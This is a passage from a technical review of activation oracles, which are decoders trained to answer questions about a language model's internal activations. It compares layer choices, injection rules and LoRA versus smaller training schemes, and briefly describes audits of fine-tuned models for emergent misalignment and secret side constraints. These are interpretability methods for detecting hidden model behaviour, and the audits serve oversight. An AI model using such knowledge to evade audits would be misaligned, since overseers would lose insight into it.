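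The vector for position *k* in the *n*-th chosen layer goes in placeholder number (*n* − 1) × *K* + *k*, where *K* is the number of positions. For example, reading layers 21 to 25 at 50 positions takes 250 placeholders, and the seventh token's five activations go in placeholders 7, 57, 107, 157 and 207. Only this regular spacing indicates that they belong to the same token, so the decoder has to learn the pattern in training. Grouping the vectors by token would put them side by side, but the existing multi-layer oracles group by layer, and it isn't known which order works better.

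The main drawback of reading more layers is a longer prompt. If each layer adds 50 tokens and the labels and question take up 30, the prompt grows from 80 tokens with one layer to 280 with five, or 3.5 times as many. Most of the decoder's computation grows in the same proportion. The number of token pairs that attention compares grows about twelvefold, but attention is a small part of the total computation for prompts this short. Longer texts are a bigger problem, since reading all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B for a 500-token text would take 18,000 placeholders. Bauer and colleagues note that the longer context also slows training.

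### What the additional layers contribute

One of Bauer's co-authors had devised multi-layer oracles and run the first experiments with them, on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The oracles were trained on the tasks used by Karvonen and colleagues and tested on the same seven sets of yes-or-no questions, none of which appeared in training. In each test, the oracle received activations from a single token near the end of the text. The table gives the average accuracy. The single-layer figures are calculated from the reported gains.

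| Target model | Layers read together | Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks | Gain over one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | about 65% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 71.6–72.2% | 6.6–7.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | about 74–76% | 8.7–11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | about 70% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 75.6–77.5% | 5.8–7.7 points |

The ranges cover versions trained on different numbers of token positions, and the higher figures usually belong to versions trained on more positions. Guessing would get about half of the questions right, so the increase from 65% to 76% is a rise from about 15 points above chance to about 26. The smaller model with three layers read did slightly better than the larger one with a single layer read. On tasks from the training data, reading additional layers made hardly any difference.

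The largest gains came from two simple tasks, identifying a text's language and determining whether a sentence is about one person or several. Accuracy on these rose from about 60% to between 80% and 90% with six layers. A likely explanation is that a model computes such basic properties in its early layers, and an oracle reading a single later layer misses some of this information. If so, the benefit may come from access to one well-placed layer for each question rather than from combining layers. The experiments didn't include the natural control, an oracle trained only on early layers.

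The multi-layer experiments measured accuracy, which may also exaggerate the gains from reading several layers. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen often answer "No" regardless of the question. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle got only 50% of the answers right, even though the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" predicted the correct answer well. An oracle can therefore become more accurate just by losing its bias towards "No", without extracting more information from the activations.

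The training data differed too. A single-layer oracle is trained on about a million examples with one layer each, whereas the smallest multi-layer versions were trained on about 400,000, each with activations from all the chosen layers. These versions outperformed the original with fewer examples, which favours multi-layer input, although the total number of activations was similar.

Bauer and colleagues tested the idea on AObench with five adjacent layers, 21 to 25. The score rose again, with the largest improvement in model diffing (finding what fine-tuning changed in a model). They report a gain of 0.05, but it is unclear from their caption whether this is relative to layer 22 or layer 18. Moving from one layer to five therefore added either 0.05 or 0.025.

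They also advise that a single layer at about 65% depth captures most of the gain, but their figures put its share at no more than half. The better single layer accounts for a third of the total improvement if the 0.05 gain is measured from layer 22, and half if it is measured from layer 18. Reading one well-chosen layer is still sensible, since it captures a good part of the benefit without lengthening the prompt.

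It is also unclear why reading five neighbouring layers should help, since their activations overlap so much. The decoder might compare them to detect what each layer has just added to the residual stream. Or it might benefit from having five placeholders per token instead of one, which gives the injected content more weight against the rest of the prompt. Feeding in the activations of layer 22 five times would separate these explanations, but Bauer and colleagues report no such test.

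They also do not compare reading more layers with reading more positions using the same number of placeholders. The 250 placeholders in the example could hold five layers at 50 positions or one layer at 250 positions. Bauer and colleagues observed that more positions reduce hallucination, but a builder with a long text and a limited context has no direct evidence for choosing between more layers and more positions.

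They list feeding the decoder more layers, or all of them, as a direction to explore. Besides requiring more compute, using all layers would make text inversion even easier, because the activations after layer 0 are close to the tokens themselves and would give the decoder nearly a copy of the text. Reading only the middle layers doesn't prevent inversion, though. Li and colleagues reconstructed texts almost word for word from layer 15 when they had the activations at every position.

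### Reading layers in order to steer

Pan and colleagues steer the target model using gradients of their decoder's loss on a chosen answer. To compute this loss, they read every layer from 0 up to the one used in training, although the decoder was trained only on the last of these. Steering this way works to some degree, but it is poor evidence that the decoder can interpret early activations, because the training layer could have supplied most of the useful signal. The weak results of Karvonen and colleagues at 0% and 10% depth are a reason for caution, even though they come from a different decoder.

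The sweeps above all look for the layer where a decoder answers best, but that layer may contain information the target model no longer uses, in which case steering there would have little effect on the model's behaviour. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained decoders to extract a model's beliefs about its user, then tested them against targeted edits to the model's internals. The decoder's output predicted how the model behaved after the edits. Repeating such a test at each read layer would show where the model relies on the information, which may be a different layer from the one where it is easiest to decode.

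## Where in the decoder should an activation be written, and how strongly?

After saving a vector *v* from the target model, the builder must choose which decoder layer to write it to, whether to replace the decoder's own vector *h* at the placeholder or add to it, and what norm to give the injected vector. These choices can be combined freely. LatentQA and activation oracles differ in all three, so comparing their scores can't show which choice matters.

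The length, or norm, of a vector *v*, written ‖*v*‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, both steps of a layer begin by rescaling their input to a standard length, so they respond mainly to its direction. But the layer then adds its update to the original, unrescaled vector, so the same update turns a long vector less than a short one. If the updates from the first few layers add up to a vector of length 10 at right angles to the injected one, they turn an injected vector of length 5 by about 63 degrees, but one of length 50 by only about 11. Stronger injections therefore keep more of their original direction through the early layers.

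### Norm matching

Karvonen and colleagues rescale the activation to the length of *h* before they add it. With a strength factor *c*, which is 1 in their oracles, the rule is

*h*′ = *h* + *c* · ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖.

Dividing *v* by its length leaves a vector of length 1 with the same direction. Multiplying by ‖*h*‖ gives it the length of the decoder's vector, and *c* scales that length up or down.

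The length of the result depends on the angle *θ* between *h* and *v*. The squared length of a sum is the two squared lengths plus twice the dot product, and here the dot product is *c*‖*h*‖² cos *θ*. This gives

‖*h*′‖² = ‖*h*‖² + *c*²‖*h*‖² + 2*c*‖*h*‖² cos *θ*,

and taking the square root,

‖*h*′‖ = ‖*h*‖ · √(1 + *c*² + 2*c* · cos *θ*).

At *c* = 1, the length ranges from zero, if the two vectors point in opposite directions, to twice ‖*h*‖, if they point in the same direction. Unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, which makes cos *θ* close to zero and the result about 1.41 times as long as *h*.

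For example, let *h* = (3, 4), which has length 5, and *v* = (0, 10). The direction of *v* is (0, 1), so at *c* = 1 the rule adds (0, 5) and the result is (3, 9). The cosine of the angle between *h* and *v* is 0.8, so the formula gives a length of 5 · √3.6, or about 9.49, which matches the length of (3, 9). If *v* is instead (0, 1000), its direction is still (0, 1) and the result is still (3, 9), so the decoder receives the activation's direction but cannot recover its magnitude.

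Adding the vectors without rescaling would have given (3, 14) in the first case and (3, 1004) in the second, where *h* makes up very little of the sum. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B occasionally produces such outliers, with activations much longer than the rest. They too normalise every activation, so their system also uses only the activations' directions.

The strength factor determines how much of the combined vector comes from the activation. The table is calculated from the formula, assuming *h* and *v* are perpendicular.

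| *c* | Length of *h*′ as a multiple of ‖*h*‖ | Activation's share of the squared length | Angle between *h*′ and the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 50% | 45° |
| 2 | 2.24 | 80% | 27° |
| 4 | 4.12 | 94% | 14° |
| 10 | 10.05 | 99% | 6° |

As *c* grows, addition turns into replacement by a very long vector. At moderate values, it preserves some of what the decoder has already computed, such as that the token is a question mark and perhaps what attention has brought in from the label "Layer 18". All the placeholders are the same character, so *h* should be similar at each of them. The decoder could learn to discount this shared part, so addition needn't hide anything about the activation's direction.

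### Why activation oracles abandoned replacement

Karvonen and colleagues first used replacement, as in LatentQA. During training, the norm of *h*, the decoder's vector at each placeholder, grew 20-fold at the write layer with injection at layer 0 and 100,000-fold with injection at layer 1. The growth at layer 1 occurred in every model they tried, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They call these norms problematic and switched to norm-matched addition to fix them.

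They don't explain the growth or specify how they scaled the injected vector in the replacement runs. Any explanation is therefore conjecture and depends on which scaling they used.

If the activation kept its original norm, as LatentQA's description suggests, the program discarded *h* as soon as the decoder had computed it. The training loss would then not have depended directly on the norm of *h*, so it would not have directly kept that norm small. But this doesn't explain why the norm grew by a factor of 100,000. It is also unclear why a large norm would be a problem in a vector that is about to be discarded, except perhaps for numerical precision.

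If they rescaled the activation to the length of *h* even when replacing it, ‖*h*‖ determined the strength of the injection. Training could then have strengthened the injection by lengthening *h*, and would have done so if a stronger injection lowered the loss. This would explain why *h* got longer, and might also explain why it grew so much more at layer 1, where two layers of trained weights can lengthen it instead of one. However, norm-matched addition also lets training strengthen the injection this way, because *h*′ gets longer in proportion to ‖*h*‖, so it isn't obvious under this explanation why the switch should have helped.

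The switch from replacement to addition may also have been a switch from unscaled to norm-matched activations. Recording the norms for all four combinations would show which change was responsible. Karvonen and colleagues report no comparison of replacement and addition on their test tasks, so the published account is a good reason to monitor norms when training a decoder with replacement, but not evidence that replacement gives worse answers.

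### Layer 0 or layer 1?

Pan and colleagues argue for writing the activation as early as possible, so that the decoder has the most layers to process it. Their sweep of read and write layers gave the following test losses, where lower is better.

| Write layer | Read 0 | Read 7 | Read 15 | Read 22 | Read 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.165 | 1.114 | 1.013 | 1.039 | 1.067 |
| 7 | 1.277 | 1.024 | 1.017 | 1.049 | 1.084 |
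| 15 | 1.374 | 1.119 | 1.076 | 1.102 | 1.129 |
| 22 | 1.435 | 1.222 | 1.171 | 1.168 | 1.176 |
| 30 | 1.564 | 1.311 | 1.269 | 1.268 | 1.261 |

Writing the activation at a late layer is clearly worse, with the loss increasing steadily from layer 7 onwards in every column. The question's tokens can use an injected vector only in the layers after the injection, and injecting at layer 30 of a 32-layer model leaves almost none.

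The evidence for layer 0 specifically is much weaker. At read layer 15, writing at layer 7 instead of layer 0 raises the loss by only 0.004, so the first seven layers seem to contribute very little to the decoder's processing of the activation. Read layer 7 is the only one where a later write layer is better than layer 0. Writing at layer 7 lowers the loss there by 0.09, possibly because the activation enters at the depth it came from. Matching the write layer to the read layer doesn't help at layer 15 or later, where it leaves the decoder too few remaining layers. The sweep also skipped write layers 1 to 6, so it doesn't establish whether layer 1 would have been better than layer 0.

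Karvonen and colleagues tested layer 1 because they suspected that a LoRA adapter could more easily use an activation written slightly further from the embeddings. The results depended on the model.

| Decoder | Training loss | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No significant difference | Not compared |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | No significant difference | Not compared |
| Llama-3.3-70B | About 10% lower with layer 1 | 1–11% worse with layer 0, on all three tasks |

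On this basis they used layer 1 for all their open-weight oracles. They acknowledge that the choice may not matter for some models, and there is no sign that it matters for the two smaller ones. But equal training loss doesn't guarantee equal results on tasks far from the training data, and they ran those tasks only on Llama.

The largest gain, 11%, was on Secret Side Constraint, where the full oracle led the best earlier white-box method by only seven points. If the 11% is in percentage points and applies to that oracle, writing at layer 0 would have put it behind the older method. The result comes from one model, so it may not generalise. It is unclear whether the comparison of layers used addition or replacement. If it used replacement, norm growth may also have affected the results, by very different amounts at the two layers.

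Pan and colleagues' preference for layer 0 is consistent with these findings. They didn't test layer 1, and their model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is close in size to the models on which Karvonen and colleagues found no difference between the two layers. Both sets of results support writing the activation early, and only the results on Llama-3.3-70B give a reason to choose between the first two layers.

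### Replacement at the input with a fixed scale

Natural language autoencoders inject even earlier. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the embedding of a special token in the verbaliser's prompt, before layer 0 has processed it, with

*α* · *v*/‖*v*‖,

where *α* is a constant. Every injected vector therefore has the same length. The activation oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 follows the same rule, but at layer 0. In both systems the length of *h* has no influence on the injection, so training can't strengthen it by lengthening *h*. The builder has to find a good constant instead.

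For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose *α* with an inexpensive proxy. Before its main training, the verbaliser learns to produce prepared descriptions of activations. They ran this preliminary stage at different scales, once with the correct descriptions and once with descriptions assigned at random, and picked the scale with the largest gap

*L*(random descriptions) − *L*(correct descriptions),

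where *L* is the final training loss. With random descriptions, the model can learn what descriptions generally look like, but the activation gives it no useful clue to the right one. With correct descriptions, it can also use the activation. The gap therefore estimates how much information gets from the injected vector into the text. (The formula in their appendix has the two losses in the opposite order, which would select the scale with the smallest gap. The order here follows their description in words.)

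The method has a weakness that they point out themselves. A large injected vector can change the loss substantially before any training has taken place, which makes different scales harder to compare. Even so, the best scale was fairly stable across models, and it led to a simple rule of thumb:

*α* ≈ the 75th percentile of ‖*v*‖ at the read layer, measured over a large body of text.

By this rule, three quarters of activations have a length of at most *α*, so a typical activation enters the verbaliser at its original length or somewhat above. This is much longer than a token embedding. LatentQA probably injects at a similar strength, if it leaves activations unscaled. An activation oracle injects far more weakly, because activations tend to get longer with depth and norm matching shortens a mid-depth activation to the length of one after layer 1.

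Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a large *α* helps because the vector then passes through the early layers with little disturbance, until it reaches layers whose weights can interpret this kind of activation. They haven't studied this closely, but the arithmetic at the start of this section supports it. In earlier work, Pan and colleagues saw the early layers differently, and injected early so that the decoder could do more processing. The tiny difference between write layers 0 and 7 in LatentQA's sweep fits Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' explanation better, because if a strong vector mostly passes through the first layers unchanged, inserting it before or after them makes little difference.

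Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the verbaliser is sensitive to *α*, but they publish no scores for the scales they tried, so a reader can't tell how much a poor choice would hurt performance. They also kept *α* fixed during the main training, although the best value could have changed by then. In informal experiments, they improved performance slightly by passing the activation through a learned affine map, a trained matrix multiplication plus a trained offset, before injecting it. They weakly recommend this for future systems. The map can adjust the vector's length as well as its direction, so it would also remove the need to set *α* by hand.

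### Trouble on Qwen3-8B

Bauer and colleagues tried this style of injection for their improved activation oracles. On Qwen3-8B, every run that used it did significantly worse than the runs that used norm-matched addition after layer 1. They say they have no formal ablation, and they don't report the scores or the values of *α*.

Bauer and colleagues explain this by the direction of vectors in the residual stream, which they compare using cosine similarity (1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). They report that the similarity is very low between the first stage of the residual stream and its neighbours, then stays fairly stable from one layer to the next. An activation from the middle of the target model would therefore fit poorly in place of an embedding but much better after the second layer, where the decoder's vectors already use what they call the correct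 basis.

This is plausible, but there are reasons to doubt that it is the whole explanation. They publish no cosine values to support it. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues as having reached similar conclusions, but that work compared writing after layer 0 with writing after layer 1 and found no difference in training loss on Qwen3-8B. Both results can be right if the sharp change of direction happens within layer 0. A builder would then only need to avoid writing at the embedding itself, and the second layer would have no special advantage.

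The affine map could rotate an activation into the directions that embeddings use, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that learning such a map gave only a small improvement. This suggests that a mismatch of directions is not the main obstacle, though their training method was different and their models may have learned to deal with the mismatch in other ways.

The simplest alternative explanation for the failed runs is a badly chosen scale. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that results depend on *α*, and Bauer and colleagues describe a sweep of strengths that started from the norm-matched formula. The failed runs also differed from the successful ones in write layer, replacement and scaling, so even measuring the gap carefully wouldn't have shown which difference caused it. Which weights are trained could matter as well. The Claude oracle, which uses a fixed scale successfully, has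 all of its decoder's weights trained, and Karvonen and colleagues suspected that LoRA adapters in particular have trouble with activations close to the embeddings. LatentQA is a partial counterexample because it combines an adapter with replacement at layer 0.

The report is still useful to someone starting from Qwen3-8B and an existing activation-oracle recipe, because several runs failed in the same way and norm-matched addition worked without a search for *α*. But the report is weak evidence against fixed-scale injection in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used fixed-scale injection to train working autoencoders on several open models, although they evaluated them on measures other than question answering.

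### Doubling the strength

Bauer and colleagues also varied the strength of the norm-matched rule and settled on *c* = 2. The overall gain on AObench was marginal, but their hallucination score (higher is better) rose from 79% to 85%. They consider this improvement large enough to justify choosing the strength carefully.

The 85% is a normalised average of four AObench evaluations, not the share of answers free of hallucinations. One evaluation checks whether an answer contains invented details that the context clearly rules out, and another checks whether the oracle confuses the subject of a problem with something unrelated. The other two test whether the oracle notices that the target model lacks a piece of information it needs, and whether it can predict the numbers in an equation. An oracle could improve on several of these by extracting more from the activations, even if it remained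 just as ready to guess when it found nothing. The increase is good either way, but an auditor can't assume from it that a stronger injection will make an oracle admit ignorance.

Bauer and colleagues suggest that language models tend to give roughly equal weight to all tokens. A single token in ordinary text rarely determines the whole of a long answer, but one placeholder in a decoder's prompt may have to. A vector with a larger norm would help to counteract this tendency.

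Another possible explanation is geometric. If the vectors are perpendicular, half of the squared length of *h*′ still comes from a question mark at *c* = 1. Doubling the strength reduces this to a fifth, so the activation is clearer, and the longer vector also changes less in the layers that follow. Attention steps rescale their inputs, so a longer vector attracts more attention only if its direction has also changed. Lengthening *h* and the activation by the same factor could separate these effects, because *h*′ would grow longer without changing direction at the point of injection. No one appears to have tried this.

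Whichever explanation is right, the benefit of increasing *c* is limited in principle. Each doubling removes less of the question mark than the one before, as the table above shows, and very long vectors bring back the concern about norms. The published results give a reason to try *c* = 2 on Qwen3-8B, but they don't show that it is the best value there or that other models would benefit.

### Difference vectors

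Norm matching makes it easy to inject vectors that never occurred as activations. One example is the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original version on the same prompt,

*v* = *a*(fine-tuned) − *a*(original),

where each *a* is the activation at the same layer and token. Whatever the two models have in common cancels out, including most of the prompt's content, and what remains reflects the fine-tuning. Such a vector may be much shorter than an ordinary activation. If the program replaced or added it at its original length, the decoder might receive a signal far weaker than any in its training data. Norm matching gives it the same strength as everything else.

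Karvonen and colleagues tested this in the audit of six fine-tuned models described earlier. They call it an emergent misalignment audit because some models that learn one narrow kind of bad behaviour also misbehave on unrelated requests. The oracle had never been trained on difference vectors, and the researchers tried only one question with it. It scored about 2 out of 5, level with the specialised method, the Activation Difference Lens of Minder and colleagues.

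The Activation Difference Lens feeds the difference vector to an untrained model with Patchscopes, and also adds it to the model's activations while the model writes text. The strength has to be tuned for each task, and the roughly 100 trial runs were for this tuning. The best setting brings the model close to incoherence. The oracle instead used the same rule and strength as for ordinary activations, which would save a good deal of work for an auditor with many models to examine.

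The score itself is weaker evidence about the oracle. A 2 is only one step above the minimum of 1, which means no valid information. However, only Qwen3-8B with risky financial advice still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at a notable rate, about 18%, so there was little for either method to find beyond the topic.

The agent that received the oracle's answers could also question both the original and the fine-tuned model before submitting a hypothesis, so the verdicts didn't come from the oracle alone. Agents without access to activations did only slightly worse. The experiment shows that an oracle can get usable information from an unfamiliar kind of vector, but the vector added little to the final score. Karvonen and colleagues didn't repeat the audit without norm matching, so norm matching is convenient and works, but it hasn't been shown to be necessary.

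Losing the magnitude also matters more for differences than for ordinary activations, because the length of a difference vector indicates how much fine-tuning changed the model at that token. After norm matching, a trivial change is as strong as a drastic one. If two models were practically identical, the rule would amplify rounding errors to full strength, and the decoder would be describing noise. If they were exactly identical, *v* would be zero and the rule would divide by zero. The audit rescaled the difference at each token separately, which also removed information about which token had changed most.

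An auditor can avoid most of this by recording the lengths before the injection, which takes no extra work. A very small difference would be a reason not to trust the oracle's description. A builder could also put the length into the prompt as text, next to the layer number, though the decoder would have to be trained to use it.

### SAE features

A sparse autoencoder represents an activation approximately as

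*v* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a direction from the dictionary, and each *f* is the strength of that feature at the token, zero for most of them. To ask a decoder about one feature, a researcher injects its direction *d*. But *d* by itself has no natural strength. Its length is a convention of the autoencoder's training, and *f* varies from token to token. Norm matching resolves this by giving every feature the same length as the decoder's own vector.

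Karvonen and colleagues used features in this way as additional training data. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B at 25%, 50% and 75% depth, each with 65,000 features, of which about 80 were active at a typical token. They automatically generated explanations for the first 20,000 features of each autoencoder and kept those that predicted the feature's activity well enough. This left about 45,000 explanations and cost roughly $1,000. Four yes-or-no questions about each explanation gave 180,000 training examples. For a feature that responded to scenes in sports stadiums, for instance, the decoder received the feature's direction at a single placeholder and was asked whether the feature was related to sports, and whether it was related to libraries. In a second task, the decoder had to produce the five passages that activated a feature most strongly.

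After this training, the oracle was much better at describing features, so a norm-matched direction evidently carries enough information to learn from. But it didn't surpass the standard method of automatic explanation, in which GPT-5 mini works from example texts. The training also brought modest gains on some unfamiliar yes-or-no tasks, but little or no improvement on the auditing tasks, and slightly worse results on a few of them. Karvonen and colleagues decided that these gains were too small to justify including the feature data in the final training mixture. The oracles they released can take a feature's direction as input, but they weren't trained to describe one.

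## Which weights should be trained, and must the decoder be a copy of the target model?

Most builders start from a copy of the target model, freeze its weights and train a LoRA adapter. This takes little compute and works well, but a builder could train far more or far less of the decoder, and could separately choose to start from a different model.

### How a LoRA adapter works

A language model's layers consist mostly of large matrices. In Qwen3-8B, some of these turn a vector of 4,096 entries into another vector of 4,096 entries, so each holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the matrix *W* alone and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, beside it. For an input vector *x*, the decoder computes

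*Wx* + (*α*/*r*) · *B*(*Ax*),

where *r* is the rank and *α* is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns, so it reduces the input to *r* numbers. *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns and expands those numbers to full size again. At rank 64, the two matrices together hold

64 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 numbers,

or about 3% of the matrix they correct. Training usually begins with *B* set to zero, so the decoder starts out behaving exactly like the model it was copied from.

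Karvonen and colleagues trained their open-weight oracles using adapters with rank 64 and *α* = 128 on every linear layer in the attention and feed-forward blocks. For Qwen3-8B, this comes to about 175 million trained parameters, roughly 2% of the model.

### One set of weights for two models

With a LoRA adapter, a program needs only one copy of the large weights, because it can run the target model with the adapter off and the decoder with the adapter on. For each training batch, Karvonen and colleagues switched the adapter off, ran the target model on the source texts and kept its activations. They then switched the adapter on and trained the decoder on those activations.

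Generating activations during training also saves disk space. One activation with 4,096 entries takes about 8 kilobytes in the usual 16-bit format, so storing 50 activations for each of a million examples would take about 400 gigabytes. Generating them instead requires an extra run of the target model each time, but that run needs no gradients.

Training an adapter also takes less memory than training the whole model. The usual optimiser keeps a gradient and two running averages for every weight it trains. This is manageable for the adapter's 175 million weights, but for the whole model's eight billion it takes several times as much memory as the model itself. Karvonen and colleagues report the following training times on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

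| Decoder | Training time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | about 10 H100-hours | One H100 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | about 12 H100-hours | One H100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | about 90 H200-hours | Four H200s, with weights in 8-bit precision |

Even the largest of these runs takes less than a day on four chips, so the compute needed for training is not much of an obstacle for an auditor who already has the hardware to run the target model.

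### Learning rate and rank

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Karvonen and colleagues tried six rates between 0.000001 and 0.0003 on Gemma-2-9B-IT. With the full training mixture, results on four evaluations stayed fairly stable at every rate except the highest, where the training loss was much worse. They chose 0.00001 for all their open-weight oracles.

The decoder trained only on the LatentQA dialogues was more sensitive to the learning rate than the one trained on the full mixture, especially on User Gender. Comparisons between the two therefore depend partly on the learning rate, and the gap on User Gender might be larger or smaller if each decoder were trained at its own best rate.

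The evidence on rank is mixed. Huang and colleagues varied the rank of the adapter in their predictive concept decoder and found no significant improvement. But they were studying how interpretable the concepts were, which is only indirectly related to how well the decoder answers questions.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which describes a decoder that can read other models' activations, reports contrary results. With a rank-16 adapter, the validation loss was between 1.676 and 1.686 for three designs of the network that converts the activations. It fell to 1.639 with rank 64 and a converter of intermediate size. Repeated runs of a similar set-up varied by only about 0.001, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. A decoder may have more to learn when it reads another model's activations. For a decoder that starts as a copy of its target, rank 64 is a safe choice at these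 prices, but nobody has shown that the rank needs to be that high.

### Training all the weights

The activation oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 is the main example of full fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues found it more sensitive to the learning rate than the LoRA oracles. Changing the rate sometimes raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions but lowered it on open-ended ones, or the reverse. They chose a rate using other evaluations and say their qualitative findings would have held at other rates.

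Full fine-tuning may not have caused this, since the Claude oracle differed from the others in many other ways. For example, in the prediction task it predicted only earlier text, while the open-weight oracles also predicted later text.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. (The first author is Belinda Li, not the Millicent Li whose team studied text inversion.) Belinda Li's team trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own SAE features, once with all weights and once with LoRA. A language-model judge gave the descriptions 76.2 out of 100 with full fine-tuning and 76.0 with LoRA. On vectors unlike those in training, LoRA did as well or slightly better. At least for this task, training the other 98% or so of the weights did not noticeably improve the descriptions.

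Full fine-tuning also requires a second complete model to produce the activations, because training changes the original weights and there is no adapter to switch off to recover them.

### Training far fewer weights

If training 2% of the weights is enough, perhaps a much smaller fraction would do. The table shows how small a fraction researchers have tried.

| What is trained | Trained numbers | Model | Result |
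|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | about 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | Level with LoRA at describing features |
| Rank-64 LoRA adapter | about 175 million | Qwen3-8B | The standard activation oracle |
| Steering vectors | about 295,000 | Qwen3-8B | Near the standard oracle on Taboo, clearly behind on PersonaQA |
| A scale and an offset for the injected vector | 4,097 | Llama-3.1-8B | Slightly behind a rank-4 LoRA adapter at describing features |

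A steering vector is a fixed vector that a program adds to the residual stream. *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*, a preliminary post from 2026, tests whether such vectors can replace the LoRA adapter. The decoder has one after the attention step and one after the second step of each of its 36 layers, which gives

36 × 2 × 4,096 = 294,912

trained numbers, about one six-hundredth of the adapter. The training data were nearly the same as for the original activation oracle.

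A steering vector is the same for every input. It can push the decoder towards answering questions about placeholders, but it can't change how any of the matrices process an activation. Near-equal performance on Taboo therefore suggests that an unmodified Qwen3-8B already has much of the ability to interpret its own activations, and that training mainly brings this ability out.

On PersonaQA, the new decoder answered only 6.8% of open-ended questions correctly and was more sensitive to the text that the activations came from. A different prompt for the target model raised accuracy to 11.5%, compared with about 14% for the open-weight activation oracles. The larger adapter therefore seems to help somewhat on the harder task. These results come from one model in an informal post and need repeating before anyone relies on them.

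The same post reports a test of both decoders without injected activations. The steering-vector decoder fell to chance, as it should, but the published LoRA oracle still answered 60% of PersonaQA's yes-or-no questions correctly, when guessing would give about 50%. An adapter with 175 million parameters can evidently learn habits of answering that don't depend on the activations. The post also mentions a suspected bug in the original evaluation code, which would make these scores hard to compare with the published ones. Even so, the oracles' good yes-or-no results on PersonaQA are weaker evidence than they seemed that the target models' activations contain the facts.

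### Training only the input

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, leave the whole language model frozen and train only a conversion of the injected vector. Their smallest useful version replaces the placeholder's embedding with

*f*(*v*) = *αv* + *b*,

where the scale *α* is a single number and the offset *b* is a vector. For a model with 4,096-entry vectors, that makes 4,097 trained numbers. The training data are vectors with known labels, such as SAE features paired with automatically written descriptions.

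Without training, the loss on held-out SAE features was 4.83. Training the scale alone lowered it to 4.54, and adding the offset lowered it to 1.79. The best of the larger converters reached 1.62. The offset accounts for about 85% of the total improvement, even though it is the same for every vector and so can't contain information about a particular one.

Among other things, the offset supplies the answer format. When Pepper and colleagues trained on labels written in capitals, the model answered in capitals, and when they injected a zero vector, it produced generic descriptions typical of the training data. A large drop in loss is therefore weak evidence that a decoder has become better at reading activations, because much of the drop can come from learning what answers usually look like.

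The converter also improved reading in other tests. Pepper and colleagues took vectors from prompts that asked about nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topics, and checked whether the description of a held-out vector was closest to the right topic. The untrained method succeeded about 1% of the time and the converter with 4,097 parameters 79%, with six attempts per topic. A version with a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix reached 94%.

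That larger version, the full matrix, did worse on unfamiliar kinds of vectors. Pepper and colleagues trained both versions on the Wikipedia topics, then tested them on SAE features. They had a model write texts to fit each description and counted how often the feature responded to them. The feature responded 39% of the time with the small version, 22% with the full matrix, and 30% with no training. The full matrix had apparently learned patterns specific to the topic vectors, which vary mainly along about 200 directions.

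Pepper and colleagues also trained activation oracles with rank-4 LoRA adapters on the same data. The adapters scored 81.6% on topics and 62.3% on SAE features, compared with 82.9% and 59.2% for input converters. The two converter scores seem to come from different versions, since the 82.9% matches the score reported for the full-matrix version and the 59.2% belongs to the 4,097-number version. A single input converter therefore didn't match LoRA on both tasks, though Pepper and colleagues call the performance comparable.

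The most interesting test used ordinary activations. Given "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", the target model correctly answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. Pepper and colleagues searched for unstated links like this in 500 questions, generating ten descriptions for every token and layer. The trained version mentioned the link at least once in 91% of the questions, and the untrained version did so in 56%. But in the questions where both versions succeeded, only about 4% of the trained version's descriptions mentioned the link. This is good evidence that the information is in the activations, but someone who didn't already know the link would have had trouble picking it out from the other descriptions.

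In the usual LoRA arrangement, the activations come from the target model with the adapter off, so fine-tuning changes only the interpreter. Pepper and colleagues' objection that fine-tuning changes the model under study therefore doesn't apply there. Their better argument is that training only 4,097 parameters leaves little room to learn misleading shortcuts. However, the resulting decoder can answer only one question, in effect "What does this vector mean?" They haven't tested whether the method can recover secrets that fine-tuning put into a model, so it isn't yet a substitute for an activation oracle.

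### Why another model needs a map

All the decoders above except the one in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* begin as copies of their target. A copy has an advantage because it starts with the same residual stream directions as the target, and these directions are largely arbitrary. Rotating every vector in a model's residual stream in the same way, and adjusting the weights to compensate, would leave the model's text unchanged but change which direction represents French. There is therefore no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same directions.

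A decoder from another model therefore needs a map between the two sets of directions, like the projection in an image-language model. The simplest is a matrix *W* and an offset *b*. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes how to fit one on ordinary text without any labels. Both models process the same text, and the program pairs their activations at each token. Let *x*ᵢ be the target's activation at token *i*, *y*ᵢ the decoder's own activation there, *N* the number of tokens and *d* the number of entries in *y*ᵢ. Training then minimises

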